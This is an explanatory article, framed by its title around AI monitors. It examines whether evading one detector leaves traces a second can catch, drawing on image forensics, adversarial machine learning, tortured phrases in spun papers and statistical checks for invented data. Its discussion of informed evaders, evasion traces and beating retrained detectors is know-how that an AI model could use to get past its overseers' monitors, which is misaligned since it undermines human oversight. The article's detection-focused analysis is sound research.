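# Whether evading one AI monitor leaves traces that another monitor can catch

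## What evading a detector changes and what a second detector could see

A detector is a program or a person that gives an output a score and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Universities run detectors on essays to find copied or machine-written passages. AI companies run detectors, usually called monitors, on their own models while the models work. Evasion means changing an output, or the system that produces it, so that a given detector no longer flags the output.

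The change often has effects the evader didn't intend. Software that replaces words with synonyms can get a copied passage past a plagiarism checker but leave odd phrases in the text. *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) collected examples from published papers, including "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". A human reader notices that phrase at once. Other evasions may leave nothing for anyone to notice. Whether an evasion leaves a trace depends on how it changes the features of the output that the evaded detector ignores.

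### What a detector leaves out

No detector measures everything about an output. A photograph holds millions of numbers, and a forensic program reduces them to a few, sometimes to one, before it decides whether someone has altered the picture. Böhme and Kirchner (2012), in *Counter-Forensics*, a survey of how forgers defeat image forensics, point out that the fewer features the program reads, the easier the forger's job is. The forger only has to move those features into the range where untouched photographs lie, and the picture can still differ from an untouched photograph in other ways.

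Böhme and Kirchner call this kind of evasion targeted, and think a program with a different or better model of images would probably catch it. A universal evasion would have to keep as many properties as possible normal, including ones that only unknown detectors measure. Combining all the known targeted tricks does not generally achieve this, because they interfere with one another.

A feature that the evaded detector ignores but a second detector uses may survive the evasion unchanged. If it does, and it gave the hidden thing away before, the second detector can still use it. For example, every camera sensor leaves a faint noise pattern, or fingerprint, in its pictures, and a forger can add another camera's pattern to make a picture look as if it came from that camera. But the true camera's pattern is still in the picture, somewhat distorted, and Böhme and Kirchner note that a thorough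 investigator may find the strong match with it suspicious.

The evasion may instead push the feature out of the normal range, which creates an evasion trace, a new sign found in neither the original nor ordinary content. For example, some forgers hide an object in a photograph by covering it with a patch copied from elsewhere in the same picture. Detectors look for this by matching keypoints, small distinctive spots that appear in both places. Erasing the keypoints prevents the match but leaves a richly detailed area with hardly any keypoints, which is unusual in ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Multimedia Forensics*, a 2018 survey by Barni, Stamm and Tondi, lists a detector that other researchers built to catch this erasure.

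Security researchers have a formal notion close to the evasion trace. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), the evader starts from an item with features x and calculates an ideal shift δ that would fool the detector. The evader must then make the change in a real object, whose features end up at x + δ + η, where η represents the "side-effect features". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) describes these, for network traffic, as features that change only because the altered traffic must still satisfy the constraints on real traffic. If the mapping from objects to features can't be inverted, the evader generally can't calculate the exact effect of η in advance. A side effect is not always an evasion trace, because η can point in any direction, including towards normal.

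What counts as normal also depends on what the output is supposed to be. In Böhme and Kirchner's hypothetical court case about a traffic accident, traces of JPEG compression are normal in a photograph emailed to an insurer but suggest tampering in a file that a party presents as the camera's raw original.

Finally, the evasion may pull the ignored feature towards the normal range, making the second detector less likely to flag the item even though the evader never targeted that detector. This effect, called transfer, is common among machine-learning systems, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, summarises the proposed explanations. Separately trained models tend to have partly overlapping boundaries between their categories, so an item that crosses one model's boundary often crosses another's. Transfer also depends on how vulnerable the second model is and on the complexity of the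 model the evader prepared the change against.

### An invented example

Suppose a shop wants to keep machine-written reviews off its website. Detector A counts stock phrases. Reviews by people contain up to 10 per 1,000 words, and A flags anything above 15. Detector B measures average sentence length. People's reviews average between 12 and 20 words a sentence, and B flags anything outside that range. Both detectors flag a machine-written review with 30 stock phrases per 1,000 words and an average of 24 words a sentence. Someone then changes the review until A stops flagging it.

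| Review | Stock phrases per 1,000 words | Words per sentence | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical human review | 5 | 16 | passes | passes |
| Machine review, unchanged | 30 | 24 | flags | flags |
| Changed, sentences still long | 6 | 24 | passes | flags (surviving signal) |
| Changed, sentences now very short | 6 | 7 | passes | flags (evasion trace) |
| Changed, sentences now ordinary | 6 | 15 | passes | passes (transfer) |

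Detector A gives the three changed reviews the same score, so its operator cannot tell which of them would set off B. The seven-word sentences are typical of neither people nor the unchanged machine text, so they count as a trace of the evasion rather than a remnant of the original. Real results are less clear-cut. A changed review with 21-word sentences would still set off B, but only just, because transfer has removed most of the original signal. With a detector that uses fifty features, all three outcomes may also occur in the same item.

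No second detector, whatever its design, can beat guessing if evaded and innocent items follow exactly the same probability distribution. Böhme and Kirchner call such an evasion perfectly reliable, and they measure the distance from that ideal with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an image's probability among innocent images to its probability among evaded ones, averaged over the innocent images. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Nobody can calculate it for real photographs, because the distributions are known only through samples. Neither an evader nor an investigator who finds no sign of evasion can therefore be sure whether any remains.

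### Measuring what a detector catches

Unlike the invented ranges, real ones overlap, so every threshold produces mistakes. The true-positive rate is the share of bad items that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent items that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates.

A true-positive rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate. *Who Writes What* (2025) reprints a comparison from *RAID* (2024), a benchmark for programs that detect machine-written text. At the same untuned threshold of 0.5, one program (GLTR) wrongly flagged 99.3% of human texts and another (Binoculars) flagged none. Raising the threshold to 0.95 cut GLTR's false positives to 0.05%. To correct for this, *RAID* tunes each detector's threshold until it wrongly flags 5% of human texts, then measures how much machine text it catches. Measuring detection at 1% false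 positives uses the same procedure with a stricter limit, but few of the detectors in *RAID* could operate below 1% at all.

Such strictness is needed because innocent items usually far outnumber bad ones. If a detector screens a million innocent items and 1,000 bad ones at a false-positive rate of 1%, it raises 10,000 false alarms. Even if it catches 900 of the bad items, only about 8% of its flags are correct. At a rate of 0.1%, with the same 900 caught, nearly half the flags would be correct. Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) applies the 1% false-positive rate that Turnitin claimed for its AI detector to the 75,000 student papers the university submitted to Turnitin in 2022. At that rate, about 750 papers would have been wrongly labelled as partly machine-written. This assumes that all 75,000 were human work, which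 seems fair because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November that year.

Many experiments report a different number, the AUROC, which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad item a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic, the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The AUROC is convenient because it can be computed without choosing a threshold, but this also means that it averages over thresholds nobody would use, including those that flag more than half of all innocent items.

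*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) shows how misleading aggregate scores such as accuracy and AUROC can be. The paper studies detectors that guess whether a particular record was in a model's training data. One simple detector was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members, but it identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and did no better than chance at any false-positive rate below 20%. The paper contrasts it with a hypothetical detector that recognises one member in a thousand with certainty and guesses about everyone else. That detector's AUROC would be barely above 0.5, even though it would completely breach the privacy of the people it recognises.

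A detector with a higher AUROC can still be worse at low false-positive rates. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) illustrates this with two detectors whose ROC curves cross. Privacy researchers still prefer strict thresholds. *LeakBoost* (2026), for example, treats detection at low false-positive rates as a main result and the AUROC as supplementary.

An AUROC well below 0.5 is informative because it means that the scores separate the two groups but rank them in the wrong order. If detector B in the review example gave higher scores to longer sentences, the changed reviews with seven-word sentences would score below nearly every human review, and the AUROC would be close to 0. Reversing the scores would bring it close to 1. In general, reversing the scores turns an AUROC of x into 1 − x, so 0.1 becomes 0.9. But somebody has to know that the order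 has flipped. An operator who has never seen evaded reviews will keep flagging reviews with long sentences and catch fewer of the evaded ones than random flagging would.

An AUROC of exactly 0.5 can also hide a detectable difference. If half of the evaded reviews had very long sentences and half had very short ones, a score based on sentence length alone would rank them no better than chance, but a rule that flagged both extremes would catch them all.

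### Retrained detectors and informed evaders

To interpret any figure for a second detector, readers need to know whether that detector was trained on examples of the evasion and whether the evader knew it was there.

A fixed detector has not changed since the evader designed the evasion, while a retrained detector has since learned from examples of it. *Adaptive Traffic Camouflage* (2026), a study of how to disguise the network traffic of household devices from observers who try to identify them, distinguishes the two. One observer trains only on undisguised traffic. Another trains from scratch on both undisguised traffic and traffic altered by the same disguise, and the study uses this second observer as its main test.

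Evasion that defeats one fixed detector may still leave signs that another could find. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) tests this with a detector that tries to tell whether particular data was used in training by examining the tokenizer, the component that splits text into the pieces (tokens) a language model processes. Removing the revealing tokens lowered the detector's AUROC to 0.548, close to guessing. An adapted version of the original test raised it to 0.653, and a test designed to detect the fragmentation left by the removal reached 0.694. This is a clear improvement, but the detector is still weak. Given one item used in training and one that wasn't, it would rank them correctly about seven times in ten.

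Barni and colleagues describe two ways to retrain a detector. The analyst can look for new features that expose the evasion and run a detector based on them alongside the old one, or can keep the old features and add items that evaded detection to the training examples. The second method works only if the old features still distinguish these items from original items and from other altered ones. Both methods need examples of the evasion, so somebody must first have caught or reproduced it. Both also assume that the evader keeps targeting the old detector.

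An evader who learns about the new detector will not do that. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) retrained a published detector on altered images of handwritten digits. It caught 98.5% of new altered images from an evader unaware of it, but an evader with full knowledge of it succeeded every time. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) defines an intermediate case, in which the evader knows the type of detector and which features it reads but has no access to its design or training data. Such an evader has to hope that an attack developed against another model also works on this detector. Many published defences have held up only against weak evaders, and NIST advises developers to test defences against strong evaders who adapt to them.

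A high detection rate against an evader unaware of the detector shows that evasion leaves a detectable sign, but is only weak evidence of how long that sign will last. A low rate for a fixed detector shows that this detector fails, though a retrained one might succeed. Neither rate gives the joint miss rate, the share of bad items that every detector in a set fails to flag, because that depends on whether the detectors miss the same items.

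If both sides keep adapting, the result depends on who moved last, and Barni and colleagues see no way to predict where the process ends. Some researchers have used game theory to avoid this problem. In one study, a forger removes a segment from a video or adds one, then hides the edit. The analyst runs one detector for the edit and another for traces of the hiding. Hiding the edit less thoroughly leaves fewer new traces but more evidence of the edit itself, so the forger must choose how thoroughly to hide it, while the analyst chooses the two detectors' thresholds. The researchers then look for the equilibrium, the pair of choices at which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. The detection rate at that point doesn't depend on who moved last.

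## Tortured phrases in papers rewritten to escape plagiarism software

Plagiarism checkers such as Turnitin and PlagScan compare a document with a large collection of earlier texts and report what percentage of it matches. They look for identical strings of words, so replacing some of the words with synonyms breaks the matches. Websites have offered to do this automatically, often for free, for more than a decade. Programs of this kind, such as Spinbot, are called spinners.

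Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, measured how well spinning hides copied text from Turnitin and PlagScan. They built documents from paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, research papers and student theses, ran copies through two spinners, and submitted the originals and the spun copies to both checkers. Turnitin matched 98.7% of the text in the unaltered Wikipedia documents but only 30.2% after Spinbot had rewritten them. PlagScan's figure fell from 65.0% to 0.5%. If a plagiarist copies only a few paragraphs and spins them, the match is often too small for the checker to report.

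### Why the damage falls on technical terms

A spinner replaces words one at a time. This does little harm to everyday language, where most words have a near-equivalent. *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (Martel, Lentschat and Labbé, 2024) gives the example of "The cat is eating its food", which might become "The feline is savoring its meal". But technical terms work as names, so replacing their words with synonyms can destroy their meaning. "Random forest" is the name of a statistical method, and swapping each word for a passable synonym can turn it into the meaningless phrase "arbitrary timberland".

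Cabanac and colleagues, who coined the term "tortured phrases" for such expressions, also found "subterranean insect province" for "ant colony" and "credulous Bayes" for naïve Bayes, a simple classification method. The rewriting also garbled abbreviations. In one passage, CNN, which stood for convolutional neural networks, became "Cable News Network".

Tortured phrases are traces of evasion because they appear in neither the copied source nor ordinary papers. A plagiarism checker misses them because it only detects matching text. The same phrases recur across many papers, so they are searchable. Martel and colleagues think they may recur because the rewriting software's vocabulary changes little over time.

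Teachers noticed the pattern before publishers did. Retraction Watch's *A troubling new way to evade plagiarism detection software* describes how Ann Rogerson, a business lecturer in Australia, was puzzled by a student's phrase "worker execution audits". After another student asked her about paraphrasing tools, she typed "employee performance reviews" into one and it returned "representative execution surveys".

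### How researchers found the phrases in journals

Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov came across tortured phrases in computer science papers by chance in 2021. They then searched for the phrases they knew and found others in the same papers. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Bad translations signal misconduct in scientific articles*, Cabanac found 860 articles in Dimensions, a database of scientific publications, that contained at least one such phrase, including 31 in a single Elsevier journal, *Microprocessors and Microsystems*.

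The three researchers then tried a detector built to recognise text from the language model GPT-2. Of 389 abstracts from papers that the journal had accepted in under 30 days, 81% scored 0.9 or more out of 1, compared with 3% of about 139,000 abstracts from Elsevier journals in general. One paper about patients with new heart valves contained a mangled description of a water-leak detector, taken from an electronics website. The original description scored 3.5% and the mangled copy 88%. Rewriting had hidden the passage from plagiarism software but raised its score on the GPT-2 detector, which the plagiarist probably never considered.

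That detector was too unreliable to settle the matter. It also gave scores of 0.9 or more to 36% of a sample of Chinese abstracts that the researchers had run through Google Translate, and it gave a garbled passage about football-playing robots only 0.015. Better evidence was that Spinbot returned the tortured phrases when the researchers entered the correct technical terms. Elsevier conducted its own investigation and retracted or removed 165 articles.

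The journal's median time from submission to acceptance had also fallen, from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021. Any competent reader could have seen the trace, and reviewers or editors should have noticed the strangest passages, but apparently nobody with the power to reject the papers had read them carefully.

### The Problematic Paper Screener

Cabanac and his colleagues turned the search into a public website, the Problematic Paper Screener. According to Cabanac (2025), it scans 130 million papers every week. One of its detectors looks for tortured phrases. Others look for nonsense papers generated by a program called SCIgen, leftover chatbot text such as "Regenerate Response", and citations of retracted work.

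The first search used 30 phrases, but the Problematic Paper Screener's *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature* lists several thousand. Some entries count only under certain conditions, such as "bosom", which counts only if the paper also contains "breast". Others match if their words appear anywhere within a five-word window.

A single match can be weak evidence. A search for "professional system", a spun version of "expert system", finds 9,010 papers, and one for "activity unit" finds 35,803, many of them presumably innocent. The Transmitter's *publisher retracts autism paper after spotting tortured phrases* reports Cabanac's view that one awkward phrase may be a coincidence or a sign of weak English, but the autism paper contained 25.

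Cabanac counts papers with at least five tortured phrases each, and had nearly 19,000 in January 2025. Martel and colleagues reported 11,945 flagged papers as of October 2023. Every phrase added to the list also catches old papers, so the increase does not show that spinning had become more common.

The software also makes mistakes. In *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues compared the screener with a new program that searches the text of articles directly. They checked 200 results by hand. Both programs had correctly found a listed expression in 100 of them. Another 48 were false positives, caused by the way the database indexes and searches text, and 52 were false negatives, partly because the new program skips figures, tables and references. This check establishes only whether an article contains a listed phrase.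 People still have to judge whether the author used a spinner.

A list can only catch phrases that somebody has already noticed, and its contributors know some scientific fields better than others. Martel and colleagues looked for unlisted phrases with SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers. They hid each word in turn, used the model to predict it from the surrounding words, and marked it as suspicious if the model had given it a low probability. If one word in a noun phrase was suspicious, they flagged the whole phrase.

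The method found 87% of the tortured phrases in the test sentences (its recall), and 61% of the phrases it flagged really were tortured (its precision). For example, it wrongly flagged "brain tumor" and missed "convoluted neural system". The test sentences contained far more tortured phrases than ordinary papers do, so precision would probably be much lower in a search of the whole literature. Martel and colleagues propose using the method to suggest new entries for the list, with experts checking each one.

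Many publishers now use the list. The Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions* names Elsevier, IEEE, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley among others, along with more than a dozen software vendors. Chemistry World's *Springer Nature launches new tool to spot awkward, tortured phrases* describes a program that checks manuscripts for these phrases on submission. If it finds several, the publisher withdraws the submission.

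Correcting the published record goes more slowly. By January 2025 the screener had contributed to more than 1,000 retractions, far fewer than the 19,000 papers with five or more tortured phrases. IOP Publishing retracted 350 papers in 2022, many of which contained tortured phrases. Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) reports that IOP has since retracted nearly 100 more conference papers, including one that discussed "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes" instead of smart grids and smart homes.

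### Better rewriting leaves less to find

The screener includes only papers in which spinning left a visible trace, so it can't be used to estimate how often spinning leaves one. In experiments, researchers avoid this problem by producing the rewritten text themselves.

Wahle and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on paragraphs that Spinbot had rewritten, then tested them on new paragraphs from Spinbot and from another paraphrasing tool, SpinnerChief. The most consistent classifier, the language model Longformer, correctly labeled more than 99% of the paragraphs in the Spinbot test as original or rewritten. When the test used SpinnerChief at its default setting, Longformer got between 63% and 76% right, depending on the source of the text, while guessing would get about 50%. Much of what it had learned was evidently specific to Spinbot.

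SpinnerChief also has a setting that replaces more words, which made its output harder for Turnitin to catch but easier for the classifiers. As the share of words replaced rose from about 13% to 19%, Turnitin's match on the Wikipedia documents fell from 74.5% to 50.1%, while the classifiers' scores rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points. Wahle and colleagues can't say whether the number of changed words explains this, because the stronger setting may also work more like Spinbot.

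Human readers were fairly good at recognizing machine-rewritten text. In an earlier survey, 73 people judged Spinbot text with 78% accuracy on average. For SpinnerChief text, 32 people from the academic integrity community averaged 66%, with individual scores from 20% to 100%. All of them knew they were looking for machine-rewritten text, unlike a busy reviewer.

Language models have since become more skilful at rewriting text than spinners. *How Large Language Models are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2022) compares SpinnerChief with two language models, BERT and GPT-3. BERT, which is smaller and older, replaces individual words with ones that fit the context, while GPT-3 rewrites whole passages. The table gives average scores, in per cent, over the same three kinds of text. The readers' scores are accuracies, and the others are F1 scores, which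 combine precision and recall. Guessing gives about 50 on either measure.

| Detector | Text rewritten by SpinnerChief | Text rewritten by BERT | Text rewritten by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 82 | 67 | 53 |
| PlagScan | 54 | 56 | 49 |
| Longformer | 73 | 67 | 53 |
| GPT-3 as a detector | 82 | 84 | 66 |

Readers could usually recognise text paraphrased by SpinnerChief, but they were close to guessing when the text was paraphrased by GPT-3. This is probably because GPT-3 can break up matching strings without changing the technical terms. It can reorder clauses and rebuild sentences, while a spinner such as SpinnerChief has to change the words themselves. Participants rated the clarity of GPT-3's versions at 3.9 out of 5, almost the same as the originals, and SpinnerChief's at 2.5.

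The drop from 82% to 53% is more informative than either figure alone, because both figures come from one group under one procedure. The readers scored much better on SpinnerChief than the integrity specialists had the year before, possibly because the texts and the procedure differed. The 2022 study also left out "I don't know" answers and rejected about a tenth of the assessments, such as those with copied or uninterpretable explanations.

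None of the automated detectors had trained on GPT-3's paraphrases, so all of them were fixed detectors in this test. GPT-3 still scored 66 at detecting its own paraphrases, which suggests that some statistical trace remained even where readers noticed nothing. A detector retrained on such text might find more of that trace. But GPT-3 dates from 2020, and plagiarists now have far better models.

### Whether tortured phrases are disappearing

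If plagiarists have moved from spinners to language models, tortured phrases should become rarer in new papers. There is some sign of this at the journal publisher Hindawi, where Clausse and colleagues found that the screener had flagged the most articles for the years 2020 to 2022. But the phrases had not disappeared by October 2023, when Martel and colleagues counted 11,945 flagged papers, 1,278 of them published that year.

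Tortured phrases could become less common in published papers even if authors kept using spinners. Publishers that screen submissions reject some papers containing them, and newer spinners may produce phrases that are not yet on the list. The list is also public, so authors can consult it. Cabanac and colleagues feared from the start that screening would provoke an arms race.

Language models do not seem to produce tortured phrases. The publisher Sage had to correct a retraction notice that blamed a language model for them. AcademicJobs' *Retraction Correction Reveals Tortured Phrases in Scientific Writing Predate AI Language Models* reports that Cabanac could reproduce the phrases with Spinbot but not with GPT models. Cabanac warns in Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer* that language models may one day generate such phrases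 as more papers containing them enter the literature. A tortured phrase would then be weaker evidence that somebody had used a spinner.

### Excess vocabulary in papers written with AI

Language models leave a different kind of mark by overusing certain ordinary words. *How Much Are LLMs Changing the Language of Academic Papers After ChatGPT?* (2025) tracked 12 such words in six databases. Between 2022 and 2024, use of "delve" rose by 1,500%, "underscore" by 1,000% and "intricate" by 700%.

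In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) used 379 marker words to estimate how many papers were written with help from a language model. They studied about 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025. They extended the 2018–2022 trend in each word's use to predict how many papers would contain it if language models did not exist.

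Let h be that predicted share, q the share of papers that actually contain the word, m the share among papers written with AI help, and β the share of papers written with such help. Then

q = (1 − β)h + βm, and so β = (q − h)/(m − h).

Nobody can observe m directly, but it can't be more than 1, so β must be at least (q − h)/(1 − h). In December 2025, half of the abstracts contained the word "these" (q = 0.50), while the earlier trend predicted 33% (h = 0.33). β was therefore at least 0.17/0.67, or about 25% of abstracts.

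A single word gives only a loose minimum for the share of AI-assisted papers. Holzwarth and colleagues get a tighter one by counting papers that contain at least one word from a larger set. If the set is large enough, nearly every AI-assisted paper contains one of its words, and the minimum is close to the true value. If the set is too large, nearly every human-written paper contains one too, and the estimate becomes unstable. With the best sets, they estimated that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers from December 2025 were AI-assisted.

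In simulations, the method was accurate to within two percentage points. The larger uncertainty is in h, because the prediction for 2025 relies on a trend that ended in 2022. If people have picked up words such as "delve" from chatbots and now use them unaided, the method counts their papers as AI-assisted. People who avoid these words lower the estimate. Holzwarth and colleagues do not know which effect is larger, but they point out that over 70% of respondents to a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley said they used language models to help them write.

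Estimates for other fields are lower. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimates that language models influenced 15.3% of abstracts in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025. It uses the simple difference between word frequencies before and after ChatGPT, which Holzwarth and colleagues show systematically underestimates the share of abstracts influenced, so the actual difference between fields may be smaller.

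Authors have reacted to publicity about these words. Geng and Trotta found in *Human-LLM Coevolution* that "delve" and several other words became much less frequent in abstracts soon after researchers pointed them out in early 2024. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising, probably because conspicuous words are easy to delete, while few authors would think to limit their use of "significant" or "these". Holzwarth and colleagues' overall estimate continued to rise through 2025, long after people had begun mocking the best-known words.

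The surviving words are very weak evidence about any single paper. A detector that flagged every abstract containing "these" would wrongly flag about a third of those written without AI. The method can estimate how many papers in a large collection had AI help, but it cannot identify which ones. By contrast, 25 tortured phrases in one paper are strong evidence against it. AI help is also not necessarily misconduct. Some publishers allow it if authors disclose it, and many researchers use it to write in a second language.

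### Innocent phrases and uncaught papers

Tortured phrases can also have innocent causes. *Copy Editors Can Play a Role in the Detection and Elimination of "Tortured Phrases"* (2024) names machine translation as one source. An author who writes in Chinese and translates the paper automatically may end up with strange terms without having copied anything. But some plagiarists also use translation to disguise copied text, turning English into another language and back again. A tortured phrase alone therefore doesn't show whether the author plagiarized, though finding the copied source would.

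Weak English alone is a less convincing explanation for tortured phrases. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) argues that they do not come from being a non-native speaker, and Cabanac and colleagues found it odd that authors would cite papers containing the standard term and then use a mangled one. The 2025 paper also says that the screener will probably flag it for quoting so many tortured phrases, and that the human check would then have to clear it.

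Missed papers are harder to count than false alarms. A plagiarist who restores the technical terms in the spun text removes the trace that the screener looks for. Rogerson said in 2017 that such edited text would be more difficult to identify, especially for readers from outside the field. The flagged papers therefore over-represent careless authors, and the number of careful ones is unknown. Discovery can also take years. Spinbot was online by January 2011, but systematic screening for the phrases began only in March 2021.

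One way to avoid this bias is to find fraudulent papers without looking at their text. Yagmur Ozturk and three colleagues did this for papers from paper mills, companies that sell authorship of ready-made papers. Ozturk explains in an interview, *« Si les éditeurs ne font rien, ils seront bientôt débordés »* (Berroir, 2026), that they collected advertisements from WhatsApp and Telegram groups and looked for the advertised papers in the conference proceedings of IEEE, an engineering society. They had expected about a hundred offers, half of which would have led to a publication. They found nearly 4,000, and 2,062 of the papers had been published.

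Ozturk says that an attentive reader can easily spot problems in these papers, such as generic content, irrelevant citations and co-authors who have never otherwise worked together. A phrase list would miss all of these, as well as invented data, which require statistical checks. The sample is biased because it covers only mills that advertise in English in groups the researchers could find. IEEE had retracted some of the papers before the study but had not retracted any more by September 2026.

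## Invented research data and the statistical checks that expose it

Plagiarism software can't detect invented data, because there is no source text to match. Human review is usually the first check that invented data faces, and it is a weak one. *Open Science at the generative AI turn* (2025) notes that most peer review does not include checks on data quality. Even experts who look closely can be fooled. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (2026) cites a blind survey in which 250 scientists tried to tell real microscope images from AI-generated ones and were right 40–51% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

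Statistical checks therefore act as the second detector, and the inventor may not have thought about them. Data invented from scratch have no original version that could leave traces, so any sign a check picks up comes from the act of inventing them.

### Why invented numbers go wrong

Someone who invents a dataset usually starts from the result it should show, such as a new treatment working better than an old one. But real data have many other properties that nobody chose, and a fabricator can easily get some of these wrong.

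One such property is how much groups differ by chance. The standard deviation measures how widely a group's members are spread around its average. If a group has n people and the true standard deviation is σ, the measured one is typically off by about σ/√(2n). With 15 people and a standard deviation of 25, that is about 4.6 points. In a study by the social psychologist Dirk Smeesters, three groups of 15 had standard deviations of 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65. In *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, Hartgerink and colleagues (2019) simulated such groups 100,000 times and found values at least this similar in only 1.21% of the simulations.

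About one in 80 studies with real data would give the same result, so on its own it is weak evidence of fabrication. Uri Simonsohn, who raised the case, also found abnormally similar standard deviations in a second psychologist's work. Both psychologists resigned after their institutions investigated.

Relations between variables are also hard to invent. In response-time experiments, for example, slower average times tend to go with more variable times. Someone who makes up each column of data separately may leave out this relation without noticing.

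Investigators also check how often each digit appears. In the last place of a precise measurement, all ten digits should appear about equally often. First digits often follow the Newcomb–Benford law, which gives the digit d a probability of log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% of numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. The law holds only for certain kinds of data that range over several orders of magnitude, such as the populations of towns.

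### The GRIM test

Some published averages are arithmetically impossible. *The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) describes a check for them. GRIM stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means.

Suppose 28 people answer a question with whole numbers from 1 to 7, and a paper reports their mean answer as 5.19. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18 after rounding, and the next possible total, 146, gives 5.21. No total gives 5.19, so either the mean or the number of people is wrong.

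With 28 people, only 28 of every 100 two-decimal means are possible, so someone who made up a mean would have a 72% chance of picking an impossible one. The test loses power as the group grows, and with 100 people or more every two-decimal mean is possible. Averaging several questions into one score has the same effect as adding people. A related test, GRIMMER, checks for impossible standard deviations.

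Brown and Heathers examined 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals and could test 71 of them. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible mean and 16 contained several. They asked for the data behind 21 of the articles and confirmed errors in nine, three of which needed extensive corrections.

A typing error or an unreported missing answer can also produce an impossible mean, so failing the test is not evidence of fraud by itself. Passing it isn't evidence of honesty either, because if someone makes up the individual answers and averages them in a spreadsheet, every mean will be possible.

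### Asking researchers to invent data

Known fraud cases, like the papers found through tortured phrases, include only fraud that was detected. Hartgerink and colleagues therefore paid researchers to invent data and compared it with data they had good reason to think was genuine.

The first of their two studies used the anchoring effect, in which people give higher estimates of a quantity after seeing a high number than after seeing a low one. The genuine data came from 36 laboratories in Many Labs, a large replication project. Another 39 datasets came from psychologists who invented means and standard deviations for four anchoring experiments. The invented results had to show that the number people saw affected their estimates but their sex did not.

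The participants knew that somebody would check their data for signs of fabrication, but not which methods they would use. The three whose data were hardest to detect as fabricated earned a bonus. All participants worked in a spreadsheet that ran the significance tests as they typed and showed a tick when the results came out as required.

The second study used the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word and respond more slowly when the word spells a different colour. Twenty-eight researchers at Dutch and Flemish universities invented average response times and standard deviations for each of 25 imaginary people. Hartgerink and colleagues compared these with real results from 21 groups of participants.

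The table gives the AUROC of each check, or a range where a check had several versions.

| Check | Anchoring study | Stroop study |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the standard deviations | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Size of the main effect | 0.73–0.76 | 0.98 |
| Relations between variables | not tested | 0.55–0.83 |
| Last digits | not tested | 0.38–0.51 |
| First digits | not tested | 0.02–0.55 |
| Too many high p-values | 0.50–0.52 | not tested |

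Participants exaggerated the effects they invented. In the anchoring study, the median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.89 in the invented data and 0.66 in the genuine data. In the Stroop study, only three of the 28 invented effects fell within the range of the genuine ones. Participants could see from a tick in the spreadsheet whether an effect was statistically significant, but not whether it was too large to be believable.

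The 0.83 for the spread of standard deviations warrants some caution because Hartgerink and colleagues got it only after seeing the data and grouping similar quantities together. Their planned version treated all the standard deviations as comparable, although one experiment asked about the height of Mount Everest and another about births per day. That version scored 0.26 or 0.54, depending on how they measured the spread. At a strict threshold, the revised check caught nine of the 39 invented datasets and wrongly flagged none of the genuine ones.

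The p-value check's failure is the most surprising, because the check had helped to expose a famous fraud by the anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if only chance were at work. When doctors assign patients to groups at random, the p-values for differences between the groups before treatment should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. John Carlisle found far too many high ones in Fujii's trials, which meant the groups were more alike than chance would make them. The psychologists who invented anchoring data did not make this mistake, perhaps because they could see the relevant p-values as they worked.

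For average response times, the first-digit check performed far worse than chance, with an AUROC between 0.02 and 0.04, because the invented data followed the Newcomb–Benford law more closely than the genuine data did. Response times fall in too narrow a range for the law to apply. At the 1% significance level, the check flagged all 28 invented datasets and all 21 genuine ones.

Even the perfect score for the Stroop data depended on having genuine data for comparison. The spread of standard deviations was statistically abnormal in every dataset, including the genuine ones, so an investigator using the usual significance threshold would have accused every laboratory of inventing data. The invented datasets stood out only because they were more abnormal than the genuine ones, and few research topics have 21 trustworthy replications for such a comparison.

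Random number generators gave participants limited help in passing off invented data as genuine. In the anchoring study, the 11 participants who used one invented effects that were less exaggerated, so effect size was less useful for detecting their data (average AUROC 0.60, compared with 0.80 for the other participants). In the Stroop study, 19 of the 28 participants used one, but the spread of standard deviations still separated invented from genuine data perfectly. These comparisons involve few participants, who chose whether to use a generator.

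Hartgerink and colleagues advise against automatically screening the whole literature, because invented data are rare. If 2% of datasets were invented and the check wrongly flagged 5% of genuine datasets, at most 29% of the flagged datasets would be invented.

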